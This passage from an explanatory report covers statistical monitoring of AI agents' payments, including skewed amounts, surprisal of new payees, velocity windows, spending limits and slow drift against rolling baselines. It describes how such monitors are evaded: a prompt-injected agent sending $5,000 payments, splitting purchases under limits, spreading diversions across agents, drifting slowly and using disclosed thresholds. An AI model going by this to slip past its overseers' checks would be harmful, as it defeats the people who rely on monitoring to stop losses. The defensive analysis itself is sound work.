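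A percentile also depends on the history used for comparison. *PersonaAgent* (2026) presents a system that rescores card payments after an existing detector has judged them. It describes a charge of between $100 and $200 at a seller of digital goods that scored at the 49th percentile against the card's own spending, but at the 90th against that type of merchant. The charge was a confirmed anomaly that the existing detector had missed.

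### Why skewed amounts mislead

Payment amounts rarely follow a bell-shaped curve. Most are small, a few are very large, and none is below zero. In the bank data behind *Anomaly detection in cross-country money transfer temporal networks* (2023), the vast majority of transfers were under €1,000, while some reached €1 billion. Agents' payments can also be lopsided, at a much smaller scale. Srivastava and Paul report a median settled payment of $0.007 and a 99th percentile of $0.25, about 36 times as much.

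Taking the logarithm of the amount often helps. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) found that the base-10 logarithm of the amount was roughly normal in a public set of European card payments, and therefore calculated the z-score from the logarithm. On this scale equal ratios are equal distances, so going from $10 to $20 counts as much as going from $100 to $200.

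For the invented agent, a daily standard deviation of $100 over 40 independent payments implies a standard deviation of about $16 for a single payment (100 divided by the square root of 40). If the logarithms of the amounts, excluding the monthly licence, are normally distributed and the mean payment is $25, the median is about $21, and the base-10 logarithms have a mean of 1.325 and a standard deviation of 0.252.

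| Payment | z-score in dollars | z-score of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| $25 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $80 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| $300 | 17.4 | 4.6 |

An operator who assumed that amounts were normally distributed would expect, from the dollar score of the $80 payment, one such payment in 4,000. The actual rate would be about one in 90, or nearly one every two days. Conversely, the dollar score understates how unusual the $3 payment is. It can never flag a payment as too small, because three standard deviations below the mean is a negative amount.

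The error multiplies the false alarms. An operator who flags payments more than three standard deviations above the mean, or $72, might expect a false alarm every 18 or 19 working days, but the skewed amounts would produce about two every three days. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn more generally that data whose logarithms are normal will typically seem to contain outliers if an analyst treats the data themselves as normal.

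Daily totals are less skewed than single payments because large and small purchases partly offset each other, but the probability of an extreme total still depends on the shape of the distribution. With a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $100, a total of $1,350 has a z-score of 3.5. A total at least that large would occur on about one day in 4,300 if the totals were normally distributed, but on about one day in 900 if their logarithms were. An operator can safely use the z-score to rank days, but should check any probability attached to it against the agent's own record.

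Bourla adds the first digit and the cents of each amount as a separate feature because, as a rule of thumb, the cents in fraudulent payments follow a different pattern. This signal is probably weaker for agents. Ling and colleagues argue that identical amounts and round numbers, which help investigators recognise scripted trading elsewhere, are normal when legitimate software pays a fixed price.

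### Rare payees and changed mixes

A payee or a payment method has no mean to measure from. Its rarity can serve instead, in the form of surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. If 200 of the agent's last 800 payments went to its main paper supplier, a payment to that supplier has a probability of 0.25 and a surprisal of 2 bits. A payment to a locksmith who received 4 of the 800 has a surprisal of 7.6 bits.

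A payee who received none of the 800 payments would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. One remedy is to treat "a payee never used before" as a separate category. If 8 of the 800 were first payments to a payee, the category has a probability of 1% and a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The new payee then looks less surprising than the locksmith, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the category covers every possible newcomer and the locksmith is one particular firm.

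Surprisal also has to be compared with what is usual for the agent. If an agent spreads its payments evenly over 200 payees, each payment has a surprisal of 7.6 bits, so that value is normal for the agent.

The surprisals of independent features add. If the agent makes 5% of its payments by bank transfer, a transfer scores 4.3 bits, and a transfer to the locksmith scores 11.9 bits. But if the locksmith accepts only transfers, the payment method follows from the payee, and adding the two scores counts the same oddity twice.

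Sometimes each payment is familiar and only the proportions have changed. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two mixes differ. The monitor averages the old and new shares, calculates how far each mix lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are a category's shares in the old mix P and the new mix Q, and a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common. A category missing from one mix does not produce an infinite value, because the average includes both mixes.

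Suppose the agent's payments have been 50% paper, 30% cleaning supplies and 20% toner, and today they are 20% paper, 30% cleaning supplies and 50% toner. The average shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. Cleaning supplies contribute nothing, and for the old mix the other two categories give 0.5 × log₂(0.50/0.35) + 0.2 × log₂(0.20/0.35) = 0.257 − 0.161 = 0.096. The new mix gives the same figure because paper and toner have swapped shares, so the divergence is 0.096.

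Whether 0.096 is large depends on the number of payments. 40 payments drawn at random from the old mix will differ from it by about 0.01 on average, so a day at 0.096 deserves attention. The five payments of a single hour will differ by about 0.10 on average by chance alone.

### Two ordinary values in an unusual pair

Suppose the monitor also records how many items the agent buys. The agent averages 200 items a day with a standard deviation of 20, and spending and items usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). One day it spends $1,150 on 170 items, which puts spending 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the item count 1.5 below. Either value would be ordinary alone, but it is unusual for the agent to spend more than average while buying fewer items than average.

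Mahalanobis distance takes the usual relationship into account. For two features with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, it is

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

For a payment of $1,150 for 170 items, D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45, so D is 6.7. If the agent had spent $1,150 on 230 items, the middle term would be subtracted, D² would be about 2.4, and D would be 1.5. If amount and item count were uncorrelated, D would be 2.1 in both cases.

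With more features, the formula is D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x holds the new values, μ holds the feature means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For ten features, the monitor has to estimate ten variances and 45 covariances from history. Ten days of data are not enough, because the estimated matrix then has no inverse. A few extreme days can also distort the matrix, just as they distort a standard deviation.

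A threshold chosen for one feature does not work the same way for several. If the data are normally distributed, a z-score is above 3 or below -3 in about 0.27% of cases, while a Mahalanobis distance over two features exceeds 3 in about 1.1%. The distance also captures only linear relationships between features. It cannot represent the pattern of an agent that buys either one cheap item or a hundred, but never fifty.

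### From several scores to one decision

Many monitors combine separate scores. The simplest method counts how many features lie outside their usual range. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026) proposes a monitor for a university information system. The monitor scores a session by the share of features outside the user's 30-day baseline. If one of four features is outside its range, the score is 0.25, no matter how far outside the feature is.

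*An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026) combines scores in two stages. The first takes the largest of several signals, each scaled so that 1 is a serious deviation. The signals include a third of the amount's z-score, a quarter of the number of other payments in the last ten minutes, and a signal for a new payee. A transfer with a z-score of 2.4, one other payment in the last ten minutes and a known payee has signals of 0.8, 0.25 and 0, so the first stage yields 0.8.

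The second stage is a weighted sum. The first-stage score has a weight of 0.153, a score for the pattern of senders and recipients has 0.122, and a neural network that reads the account's last ten events has 0.725. If the network's score is 0.2 and the pattern score is 0.1, the total is

0.725 × 0.2 + 0.153 × 0.8 + 0.122 × 0.1 = 0.28

The system's response depends on this total. Below 0.30, as with this transfer, the system logs the payment and updates the baseline. From 0.30 it asks for further authentication and places a hold the customer can lift, from 0.60 it places a firm hold and alerts an analyst, and from 0.85 it freezes the account.

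A weighted sum can hide a strong signal that taking the maximum would preserve. With these weights, a payment could score a full 1 on both the amount-and-speed signals and the pattern signal and still total only 0.275 if the neural network scored it 0. Walusimbi and Ssentongo include an override for the reverse case, where the network's confidence is at least 90% and the other scores are near zero. They learned the weights from synthetic fraud, so the weights may not suit an agent that faces different attacks.

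An operator can also set the threshold from the scores. Bourla fixes a false-alarm budget and places the threshold at the matching percentile of recent scores, recalculating it as traffic changes. If the purchasing agent's operator set the budget at 1% of acceptable payments, the monitor would raise about two false alarms in a five-day week. The operator can also consider costs when choosing the budget.

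The budget has to apply to the combined decision. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean traffic, together sent 47% of it for review. Seven independent detectors would have flagged 52%, so theirs overlapped only slightly. Using a single score repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that the largest of 40 normally distributed values will reach a z-score of 3 about 5.3% of the time. An agent that makes 40 payments a day would therefore reach that threshold on about one day in 19, even if its scores were normally distributed.

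### The $5,000 payments in Sharif's draft

Sharif's draft for monitoring AI agents scores each event by combining four components: the event rate, the mix of event categories, the choice of tool and agreement with the peer group. The score runs from 0, for behaviour identical to the baseline, to 1, for the largest deviation seen during the baseline window. Any larger deviation therefore also scores no more than 1. Sharif leaves the choice of weights to implementers.

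The draft illustrates detection with an invented shopping agent that normally produces eight events a minute, 40% of them payments. Most payments are around $40, and 95% go through the card processor Stripe. An attacker plants an instruction that makes the agent send $5,000 over x402 to a new recipient, 15 times in 30 seconds. Sharif lists four signs: the rarely used payment network, the new recipient, a rate of 30 events a minute, and a rise in payments from 40% to 100% of events. The combined score passes the alert threshold, and the monitor recommends suspending the agent.

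The methods above give some idea of how strong each sign is. A payment on a network that carries 5% of the agent's payments has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, but at 3.2 payments a minute the agent would legitimately use that network about ten times an hour. The new mix of events has a large Jensen-Shannon divergence from the old one (0.40), but the monitor can measure it only after several payments have gone out, and by the end of the 30 seconds the agent has sent $75,000.

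The recipient measure depends on whether the monitor counts payments or adds up their value. The agent makes about 1,500 payments over an eight-hour day, so the 15 bad ones are 1% by number and would hardly change a concentration index, but they account for more than half of the day's spending. The draft does not specify which to use.

Sharif's detection steps leave out the amount, which would have been the earliest sign. If the agent's payments had the same relative spread as the purchasing agent's, $5,000 would lie more than eight standard deviations above $40 on the logarithmic scale, and a monitor could have stopped the first payment. The example illustrates how the parts are supposed to fit together, but it gives no weights or threshold, so readers cannot check whether the combined score would have triggered the alert.

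### From deviation to suspicion

Flagging a payment as suspect because it deviates from the baseline assumes that the baseline describes acceptable behaviour, that the payment lies far from it, that acceptable payments seldom lie that far away, and that harmful payments do so more often. Two example purchases test these assumptions. In the first, the agent buys a $30 toner cartridge at list price from a supplier it has never used, because its usual supplier has run out. In the second, the regular paper supplier charges $32.50 for a carton that usually costs $25.

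Assume that the agent's history is clean, so the baseline does describe acceptable behaviour in both cases.

The toner payment is far from the baseline only in its payee, which has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Its amount is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale. The payment for the overpriced carton is not far from the baseline, since the payee is familiar and the amount is 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing the charge with the quoted price for that item is more sensitive, but the 30% excess still falls within the normal range. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated honest traffic, 4.8% of purchases cost more than 1.45 times the quote, and one cost 2.1 times the quote.

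Acceptable payments also deviate more often than a high score suggests. The purchasing agent sends 1% of its payments to new payees, which amounts to one every two or three days, and each of its 20 regular suppliers was once new. A price threshold low enough to catch the carton, at 1.15 times the quote, would also flag about six of this agent's honest purchases a day if prices varied as much as in Srivastava and Paul's data.

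Whether harmful payments deviate more often depends on the kind of harm. A thief who redirects an invoice needs a new payee, so a new payee is evidence of that fraud, but only weak evidence. In Walusimbi and Ssentongo's synthetic bank data, where redirected payments matched the usual amounts and only the payee was new, the system's F1 score for this category was 0.064 out of 1. F1 combines precision with the share of fraud caught. A monitor that looks for new payees will also miss overcharging by a regular supplier, because that payee is already known.

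Even when all four premises hold, most flagged payments may be acceptable. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is harmful, and half of the harmful payments go to new payees, as do 1% of the acceptable ones. Out of 10,000 payments, a monitor that flags new payees would flag about 100 acceptable payments and 5 harmful ones. A flagged payment is almost 50 times as likely to be harmful as the average payment, but about 95% of flagged payments are still acceptable. A reasonable response to the toner purchase is to confirm who the supplier is, not to treat the agent as compromised.

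Conversely, a payment that does not deviate may still be unacceptable, as with the carton. Sharif concedes more generally that his framework cannot detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline.

Comparing a payment with a better reference can reveal problems that a finer deviation score would miss. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether AI models can be trusted with money, repeat charges and prices above the listed one made up 112 of 141 recorded scam events. The benchmark recommends checking for an earlier receipt for the same item and comparing each quote with the listed price. If the paper supplier's website lists the carton at $25 on the day it charges $32.50, the $7.50 difference is visible even on the first purchase. Srivastava and Paul expect such outside references to be hard for a patient seller to manipulate, because the seller would have to raise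 the advertised price for every buyer.

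## Velocity of payments and spending

A monitor that scores payments one at a time cannot detect that there are too many of them. If a fault makes the purchasing agent buy the same $25 carton of paper 40 times in ten minutes, each payment has a familiar amount, payee and time of day, and only the velocity is unusual.

In an ordinary hour, the agent might make five payments to four suppliers for a total of $125. The velocity for that hour is five payments, $125 or four payees, depending on what the monitor measures. If one of the five payments were for the $300 toner, the count would stay at five but the total would rise to $400. A thief who tests a stolen credential with 20 one-cent payments would raise the count but hardly change the total.

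A burst of spending also differs from a lasting trend because it stands out from the periods around it. If the agent's spending instead grew by $2 a day, no single hour or day would look unusual.

Card-fraud researchers studied such measures long before agents could make payments. In *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection* (2009), Whitrow, Hand and colleagues considered it impractical to give a fraud detector an account's whole series of transactions. They combined transactions into summaries and compared this method with scoring each transaction separately. According to the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), this kind of aggregation became a template for later work, and frauds tend to come in short bursts. *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024) lists counts and sums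 over eleven periods, from 15 minutes to 90 days.

Counting payments over several periods is useful because short periods reveal intense bursts quickly and long ones reveal smaller, sustained increases. Suppose a fault doubles the agent's pace from five to ten payments an hour. A monitor that flags 15 or more in an hour has only about an 8% chance of flagging any given hour, if payments arrive independently. Over an eight-hour day, the increase from 40 payments to 80 would be easy to detect.

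### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

Suppose the firm allows ten payments an hour, and the agent makes eight at 9:55 and eight more at 10:05.

A monitor with a fixed window counts payments and resets the count to zero at the start of each hour. A burst that straddles the reset can therefore reach twice the hourly limit without a flag. For example, if an agent makes 16 payments in ten minutes, eight before 10:00 and eight after, the monitor flags nothing because each hour's count is within the limit.

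With a sliding window, the monitor stores the time of every payment. When a new payment arrives, the monitor discards times at least an hour old and counts the rest. The third payment at 10:05 is the eleventh within an hour, so the monitor flags that payment and the five after it.

A token bucket counts tokens, each of which permits one payment. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Suppose the bucket holds at most ten tokens, starts full, and gains one every ten minutes. The first eight payments reduce it from ten to two, and one more token arrives by 10:05, so three payments in the second group of eight pass and the monitor flags the other five. In any period of *t* hours, the agent can make at most 10 + 6*t* payments without a flag, or 16 in one hour and 58 in an eight-hour day.

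If the system refuses payments instead of flagging them, an agent limited by the sliding window has to wait until 10:55, when the first eight payments leave the window together and it can make eight more at once. With the token bucket, it can pay again at 10:15 and then once every ten minutes.

Companies that provide wallets for agents measure spending over different periods. Cobo's *Spend limits* describes limits on the value or number of transactions over sliding windows of one hour, 24 hours, seven days and 30 days. A payment must satisfy every limit that applies to it. Dakota, whose platform sends payments in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a constant value, usually one dollar), uses calendar periods in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It argues that a rolling 30-day window would wrongly refuse some monthly payments. For example, if the firm allowed $600 for software in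 any 30 days, the purchasing agent could pay for a $495 licence renewal on 15 February but usually not for the next one on 15 March, because the two dates are usually 28 days apart.

If budgets reset by calendar period, an agent can spend one full monthly budget just before midnight at the end of the month and another just after. Calendar periods can also surprise users in other time zones. In Dakota's example, a payment at 00:25 on 1 August, local time, counts towards July because the customer is one hour ahead of UTC, where it is still 31 July.

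A counter can also reset when an operator changes the limit by replacing the old authority with a new one. In Dakota's system, an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left if the operator raises the limit to 20,000. If the operator cancels the authority and creates a new one with the higher limit, the agent can spend the full 20,000 because the new counter starts at zero.

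AP2's *Payment Mandate* handles repeated payments in two ways. A recurrence rule can require a minimum gap between payments, such as a month, which works like a token bucket that holds one token. A budget limits the total the agent can spend under one mandate and never resets. Whoever checks the budget must add up all earlier payments under the mandate and compare the total with the signed limit.

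### How many false alarms a count produces

An operator who wants to flag unusually busy hours needs to know how often ordinary hours are busy. The simplest answer comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is μ payments an hour, the probability of exactly *n* payments is

P(n) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

For μ = 5, the probability of 15 or more payments in an hour is about 0.0002. A year of 250 eight-hour days has 2,000 working hours, so a threshold of 15 would produce roughly one false alarm every two years.

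Real payments often arrive in clusters, which makes the hourly counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. The negative binomial distribution has an additional parameter, *k*, that allows a larger variance:

variance = μ + μ² / k

If the variance is four times the mean, or 20, then *k* is 5/3 and the probability of 15 or more payments in an hour is about 4%. The same threshold produces about 80 false alarms a year, even though the agent still averages five payments an hour.

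Batch jobs are one cause of this clustering. The purchasing agent might check the stockroom and then place several orders within a minute. If it always placed orders in groups of four, and the groups arrived independently, the variance would be four times the mean and the probability of 15 or more payments would be 3.8%, close to the negative binomial figure. The daily total can still remain steady because orders placed in a morning batch do not have to be placed in the afternoon.

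Retries also cause clustering, because one failed payment can lead to several more attempts within seconds. If a supplier's payment service goes down for ten minutes, every order to that supplier may fail and then repeat when the service returns.

To return to about one false alarm in two years, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 15 to about 35. A hijacked agent could then make 34 payments of $25 in an hour, worth $850, without reaching the threshold, up from 14 payments worth $350. Counting each batch as one event would preserve some of the monitor's sensitivity, but a thief could then hide payments in a batch unless the monitor also checked its size and total value.

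These calculations use separate clock hours. A sliding window with the same threshold would produce more false alarms because it can catch a busy hour that starts at any minute. An operator with a year of records can avoid assuming either distribution by replaying the records through the chosen window and counting the flags.

The 2020 survey also recommends measuring the time since the previous transaction. This can reveal a loop at its second payment, long before an hourly count reaches 15. If the agent's payments arrived independently, a gap of one second or less would occur about once in 720 payments, or once in 18 working days. If the agent placed batches every morning, such gaps would occur every day, so the monitor would have to account for the batches.

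### Fixed and relative limits

A fixed velocity limit is an amount or count that a person chooses in advance, and it stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes. A relative limit depends on the agent's own history, for example three times its average daily spending.

Suppose the firm caps every agent at $2,000 a day. That is twice what the purchasing agent usually spends ($1,000), but 40 times what an agent that buys data usually spends ($50). If someone hijacks the data agent, it can spend $1,950 more than usual without exceeding the cap. A relative limit of three times the average would flag it at $150. For the purchasing agent, the relative limit would be $3,000, so the fixed cap would protect the firm better.

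A fixed spending limit protects the firm's money, and a limit relative to the agent's average spending helps detect a change in the agent. An operator can use both and apply the stricter one. A relative limit alone cannot guarantee a maximum loss, because a gradual increase in spending can raise the average and the limit with it.

In their simulated traffic, Srivastava and Paul set each agent's limit at between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending. A payment of $0.05 can therefore exceed one agent's limit and be ordinary for another, so a detector that uses one threshold for all agents cannot succeed in their tests.

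Limits designed for people may suit agents poorly. Sharif states, without giving data, that agents generate events at 10 to 1,000 times the rate of human users. Default limits for agents can also be too low for their work. Circle's *Custom policies*, which covers wallets holding the stablecoin USDC, gives a default of 100 USDC a month. The purchasing agent would spend that in four average payments, usually within its first hour. Operators can replace the default with their own limits per transaction, day, week and month.

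Card companies also offer limits that a person sets in advance. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can preset dollar limits and merchant categories that load directly into Visa's network. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards with limits per transaction or over a period. As of April 2026, Stripe's consumer wallet required a person to approve every purchase request, according to *Giving agents the ability to pay*, though Stripe planned to let users set spending limits and choose when agents could act without approval.

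### How much an agent can spend before detection

Three quantities determine the loss from a run of bad payments:

loss = payment rate × amount per payment × detection delay

If the purchasing agent starts sending every payment to a thief at 9 a.m. and nobody notices until 5 p.m., the firm loses 5 × $25 × 8 = $1,000. An agent that pays for individual pieces of data can lose the firm more, even though each payment is tiny. The table applies the median and 99th-percentile payments from Srivastava and Paul's production data to an invented agent that pays 20 times a second.

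| Detection delay | Loss at $0.007 a payment | Loss at $0.25 a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $8.40 | $300 |
| 1 hour | $504 | $18,000 |
| 8 hours | $4,032 | $144,000 |

At $0.25 a payment, the agent spends $5 a second. To keep the loss below $100, the monitor has to detect the problem and stop the payments within 20 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to open the first flag, the agent would already have spent $3,000, so the monitor would need to pause the agent automatically and ask for a review afterwards.

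The formula gives an upper bound only if the rate and amount are maximums. A hijacked agent can make larger and more frequent payments than before, so a loss calculated from past averages may be too low. Limits on payment size and frequency set those maximums, while a limit on total spending per hour bounds their product directly.

The wallet balance also limits the loss. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends keeping only a small working budget in an agent's wallet and refilling it on a schedule. With $200 in the wallet and a sliding limit of $50 an hour, a thief would need at least three hours to take everything. The thief could also take any money the operator added during that time. Fireblocks enforces these limits outside the agent's software, which has no spending limit of its own, so they still apply if an attacker takes control of the computer running the agent.

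Some spending can escape a limit, and an operator who calculates a maximum loss has to include it. Cobo's system skips the dollar limit and lets a payment proceed if the token's current price is unavailable. Stripe's *Spending controls* warns that a merchant may add tips or fees after the initial approval and push spending over the limit. On Circle's platform, an owner can give another party an allowance to withdraw tokens, and that party can then use the allowance outside Circle, where the limit isn't checked.

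### Rushes, loops and divided purchases

A legitimate rush and a hijacking can produce the same velocity count. If the firm moves offices and the manager asks for 30 orders by noon, the agent has good reason to exceed 15 payments in an hour. The manager could approve a higher limit that expires at noon. The extra orders, like those in a seasonal peak, should stay out of the ordinary baseline.

When Cobo's service refuses a payment, it sends the agent the current total, the limit and the time when the window will have enough room again. An honest agent can use this information to wait or ask its owner for help, but a compromised agent can use it to stay just below the limit. Sharif would bar monitors from disclosing detection thresholds to agents and would make the thresholds partly random. An operator can combine the two approaches by disclosing the hard spending limit and keeping secret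 the monitor's lower threshold for triggering a review.

A software loop may repeat payments too slowly to affect velocity. For example, an agent might pay for paper, receive an error although the payment has gone through, and pay again. An idempotency key, an identifier the agent reuses when it retries a request, lets the seller recognise the retry and avoid charging twice. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, 20.3% of settlements fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries result in a double payment because the agents do not reuse the key.

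Together these rates produce about nine double payments per 100 settlements. At the same rates, the purchasing agent would make three or four a day, raising its average from 5 payments an hour to about 5.5, which a velocity monitor would probably miss. As with the duplicate invoice, the monitor needs an identifier for the order itself, because these retries have different idempotency keys.

Structuring means splitting a purchase into smaller payments to avoid a per-payment limit. Banks use the same word when customers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. If the purchasing agent may not spend more than $500 at once, it can still buy a $900 desk with two payments of $450. Neither payment breaks the rule, and two extra payments hardly change the hourly count. The daily total for that supplier would reveal the purchase, though Srivastava and Paul's detectors caught only about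 half of the structured cases in their tests and one in nine of the velocity cases.

Splitting a payment can also be innocent. A supplier may ship one order from two warehouses and charge for each delivery separately. A shared order number can help a reviewer tell this from an attempt to avoid the agent's per-purchase limit, but the order still needs approval if its total price exceeds that limit.

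### Adding up across agents and payees

The designer of a monitor has to choose whether to total payments by agent, payee, owner or a combination of these. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) counts transactions and adds up their value over 24 hours, both for each cardholder and for each payment terminal. The cardholder totals can show unusual activity on one card, and the terminal totals can show unusual activity spread over many cards.

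Suppose a firm has ten purchasing agents, and each spends $1,000 on ordinary purchases in a day. Someone diverts another $900 in one of four ways, using suppliers from which the agents buy nothing else that day. The monitor raises a flag if one agent spends more than $1,300 in total, if one agent pays a single supplier more than $300, if the agents together pay a single supplier more than $600, or if one agent pays more than three new payees.

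| How the extra $900 leaves the firm | One agent's total | One agent, one supplier | All agents, one supplier | One agent's new payees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent makes two $450 payments to a known supplier | Flag | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Ten agents each pay $90 to the same known supplier | No flag | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| One agent pays $50 to each of 18 new payees | Flag | No flag | No flag | Flag |
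| Ten agents each pay $9 to each of ten known suppliers | No flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |

In the last case, each agent spends only $90 more than usual and each supplier receives only $90, so the firm's total is $10,900. If the agents' daily totals vary independently, the standard deviation of the firm's total is $316, which puts $10,900 at 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, below a threshold of three. The monitor might detect the diversion if it continued for several days, or someone might find it by comparing the payments with orders and deliveries.

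The most an agent can spend also depends on what each limit covers. Dakota distinguishes a budget shared among all payees from a separate budget for each payee. With a shared monthly budget of 10,000, an agent can spend 10,000 in total. With a monthly budget of 10,000 for each of three payees, it can spend 30,000, and adding a fourth payee raises the maximum to 40,000 without changing any amount in the rules. Stripe likewise allows a limit on one card or on a cardholder's combined spending across all cards.

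Fireblocks recommends a separate wallet for each agent or team, so that a compromised agent cannot spend another's money. But if one faulty update affects ten agents with $200 each, the firm can lose $2,000. The operator therefore needs a limit on combined spending as well as one for each wallet.

An attacker may also create new agents to obtain new limits. Sharif proposes flagging any keyholder who rapidly creates many agent identities, and prohibiting agents from giving the agents they create more authority than they have themselves. The second rule does not limit combined spending. If an agent with a $1,300 daily limit creates ten others with the same limit, those ten can together spend $13,000 a day. Counting their payments towards the original agent's limit would prevent this.

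Adding up more payments can reveal coordinated activity, but it can also make a small problem harder to see. A $150 excess is three times the usual daily spending of an agent that spends $50, but less than half a standard deviation in the combined total of the ten purchasing agents. Some totals require information that no single firm has. If a supplier overcharges 500 firms by $2 a day, it gains $1,000 a day, but each firm sees only a small difference. A payment network could add up the supplier's receipts across customers, but it would need the agreed prices to identify the overcharge.

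## Slow drift and references that move with it

Slow drift is a lasting change in behaviour made of steps too small to flag one at a time. Suppose the purchasing agent's daily spending starts at $1,000 and rises by $5 every working day, reaching $1,300 on the sixtieth. Each step is a twentieth of the usual standard deviation of $100, so it is hidden by the ordinary scatter of the daily totals. By the sixtieth day, the agent has spent $9,150 more in total than it would have at the old rate.

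### One rising line, several causes

Many things could make spending rise like this. The table lists six, each of which would bring the agent to $1,300 a day after 60 days.

| Cause | Payments on day 60 | Evidence outside the payment record |
|---|---|---|
| The firm hires more staff | 52 averaging $25 | Staff numbers |
| The agent fails to record some deliveries and orders the goods again | 52 averaging $25 | Stock counts |
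| An employee adds private purchases to the order list | 52 averaging $25 | Approved requests |
| Suppliers raise their prices for everyone | 40 averaging $32.50 | Published prices |
| The manager asks for better paper and toner | 40 averaging $32.50 | The manager's instruction |
| Suppliers overcharge this agent | 40 averaging $32.50 | Prices that other customers pay |

A monitor that tracks both the number of payments and their average amount can show whether the agent is buying more often or paying more each time. It can't distinguish purchases for new staff from private ones, or a general price rise from overcharging, because the payments may be identical. The transaction stream alone may therefore not show whether drift is innocent or caused by a fault or misuse.

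The pace of a change can rule out some explanations. General inflation of 3% a year would add about $30 to the agent's daily spending over a year, so it could not account for a rise of $300 in 60 working days. Staff growth could account for it if the firm had hired enough people, which the operator can check.

### How far a rolling reference falls behind

A rolling reference is a baseline that the monitor continually updates with recent behaviour, such as the exponentially weighted mean described earlier. When spending rises steadily, this mean rises too, but lags behind. The monitor measures only the gap between spending and the mean, which stops growing even though spending keeps rising.

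Let the gap be one day's spending minus the reference before that day's update. At the end of the day, the monitor raises the reference by λ times the gap. The next day, spending is higher by s. The new gap is therefore

next gap = gap + s − λ × gap

The gap grows as long as s is larger than λ × gap, and it settles when the two are equal:

settled gap = s / λ

With s = $5 and λ = 0.1, the gap is $5 on the first day, $9.50 on the second and about $33 on the tenth, and it settles at $50, or half a standard deviation. A check that flags totals more than three standard deviations, or $300, above the reference raises no alert however long the drift continues. After 250 working days, about a year, the agent spends $2,250 a day, and the monitor compares this with a reference of $2,200.

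Real totals scatter around the rising line, so an occasional day will still exceed the limit. If the totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, the drift makes such days more frequent, from about one in 580 to one in 135. A reviewer who opens one of these flags will see a single expensive day among days that look normal.

A smaller λ leaves a larger gap.

| λ | Settled gap when spending rises $5 a day | Fastest steady rise that never exceeds the $300 limit |
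|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 | $150 a day |
| 0.1 | $50 | $30 a day |
| 0.02 | $250 | $6 a day |
| 0.01 | $500 | $3 a day |

With λ at 0.01, the gap passes $300, but not until day 92. Such a slow reference also takes months to adjust to a legitimate change.

Fixed-length windows lag in the same way. The mean of the previous w days lags the current day by s × (w + 1) / 2, which is $27.50 for a ten-day window. The 90-day window that Sharif's draft recommends contains 64 working days, so its lag is $162.50, still well below $300.

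### The same drift against a frozen reference

A frozen reference is set at an approved moment and changes only when someone chooses to update it. If the firm freezes the mean at $1,000, the gap between average spending and the reference keeps growing by $5 a day and reaches the $300 limit after 60 days. Daily totals vary, so a single day is likely to exceed the limit sooner. If the totals are normally distributed, there is an even chance of a flag by day 31.

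The two references respond differently to other changes as well.

| Change in daily spending | Rolling reference, λ = 0.1 | Frozen reference, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by $5 a day | No flag | Flags from day 61 |
| Jumps to $1,400 and stays there, with approval | Flags for three days | Flags every day until the operator changes it |
| Drifts up to $1,400 over 80 days, then returns to $1,000 | Flags the return | Flags the last 20 days of the drift, but not the return |

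These results leave out the scatter and assume that the monitor also flags unusually low totals. When the agent returns to $1,000, the rolling reference is $1,355, so the agent's original behaviour looks abnormal.

The frozen reference works only if the operator maintains it. After approved growth it produces a flag every day, and reviewers may stop reading it. If the operator renews the reference automatically, it loses its advantage. For example, if the monitor replaces the mean every 20 working days with the average of the past 20, and spending rises by $5 a day, the gap between daily spending and the mean never exceeds $147.50. To keep the advantage, someone has to check why spending rose before approving the new mean.

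### Adding up small excesses

A daily check evaluates each total separately and then discards it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for detecting changes in data as they arrive, calls this "information loss" and presents the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test as a remedy. E. S. Page introduced the test in 1954 for industrial inspection.

CUSUM adds up the amounts by which spending exceeds the frozen mean, after subtracting a fixed allowance each day. For the purchasing agent, with an allowance of $50 and a limit of $500, the monitor calculates

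new sum = old sum + (today's spending − $1,000) − $50

If the result is negative, the monitor sets the sum to zero. If the sum exceeds $500, it raises a flag.

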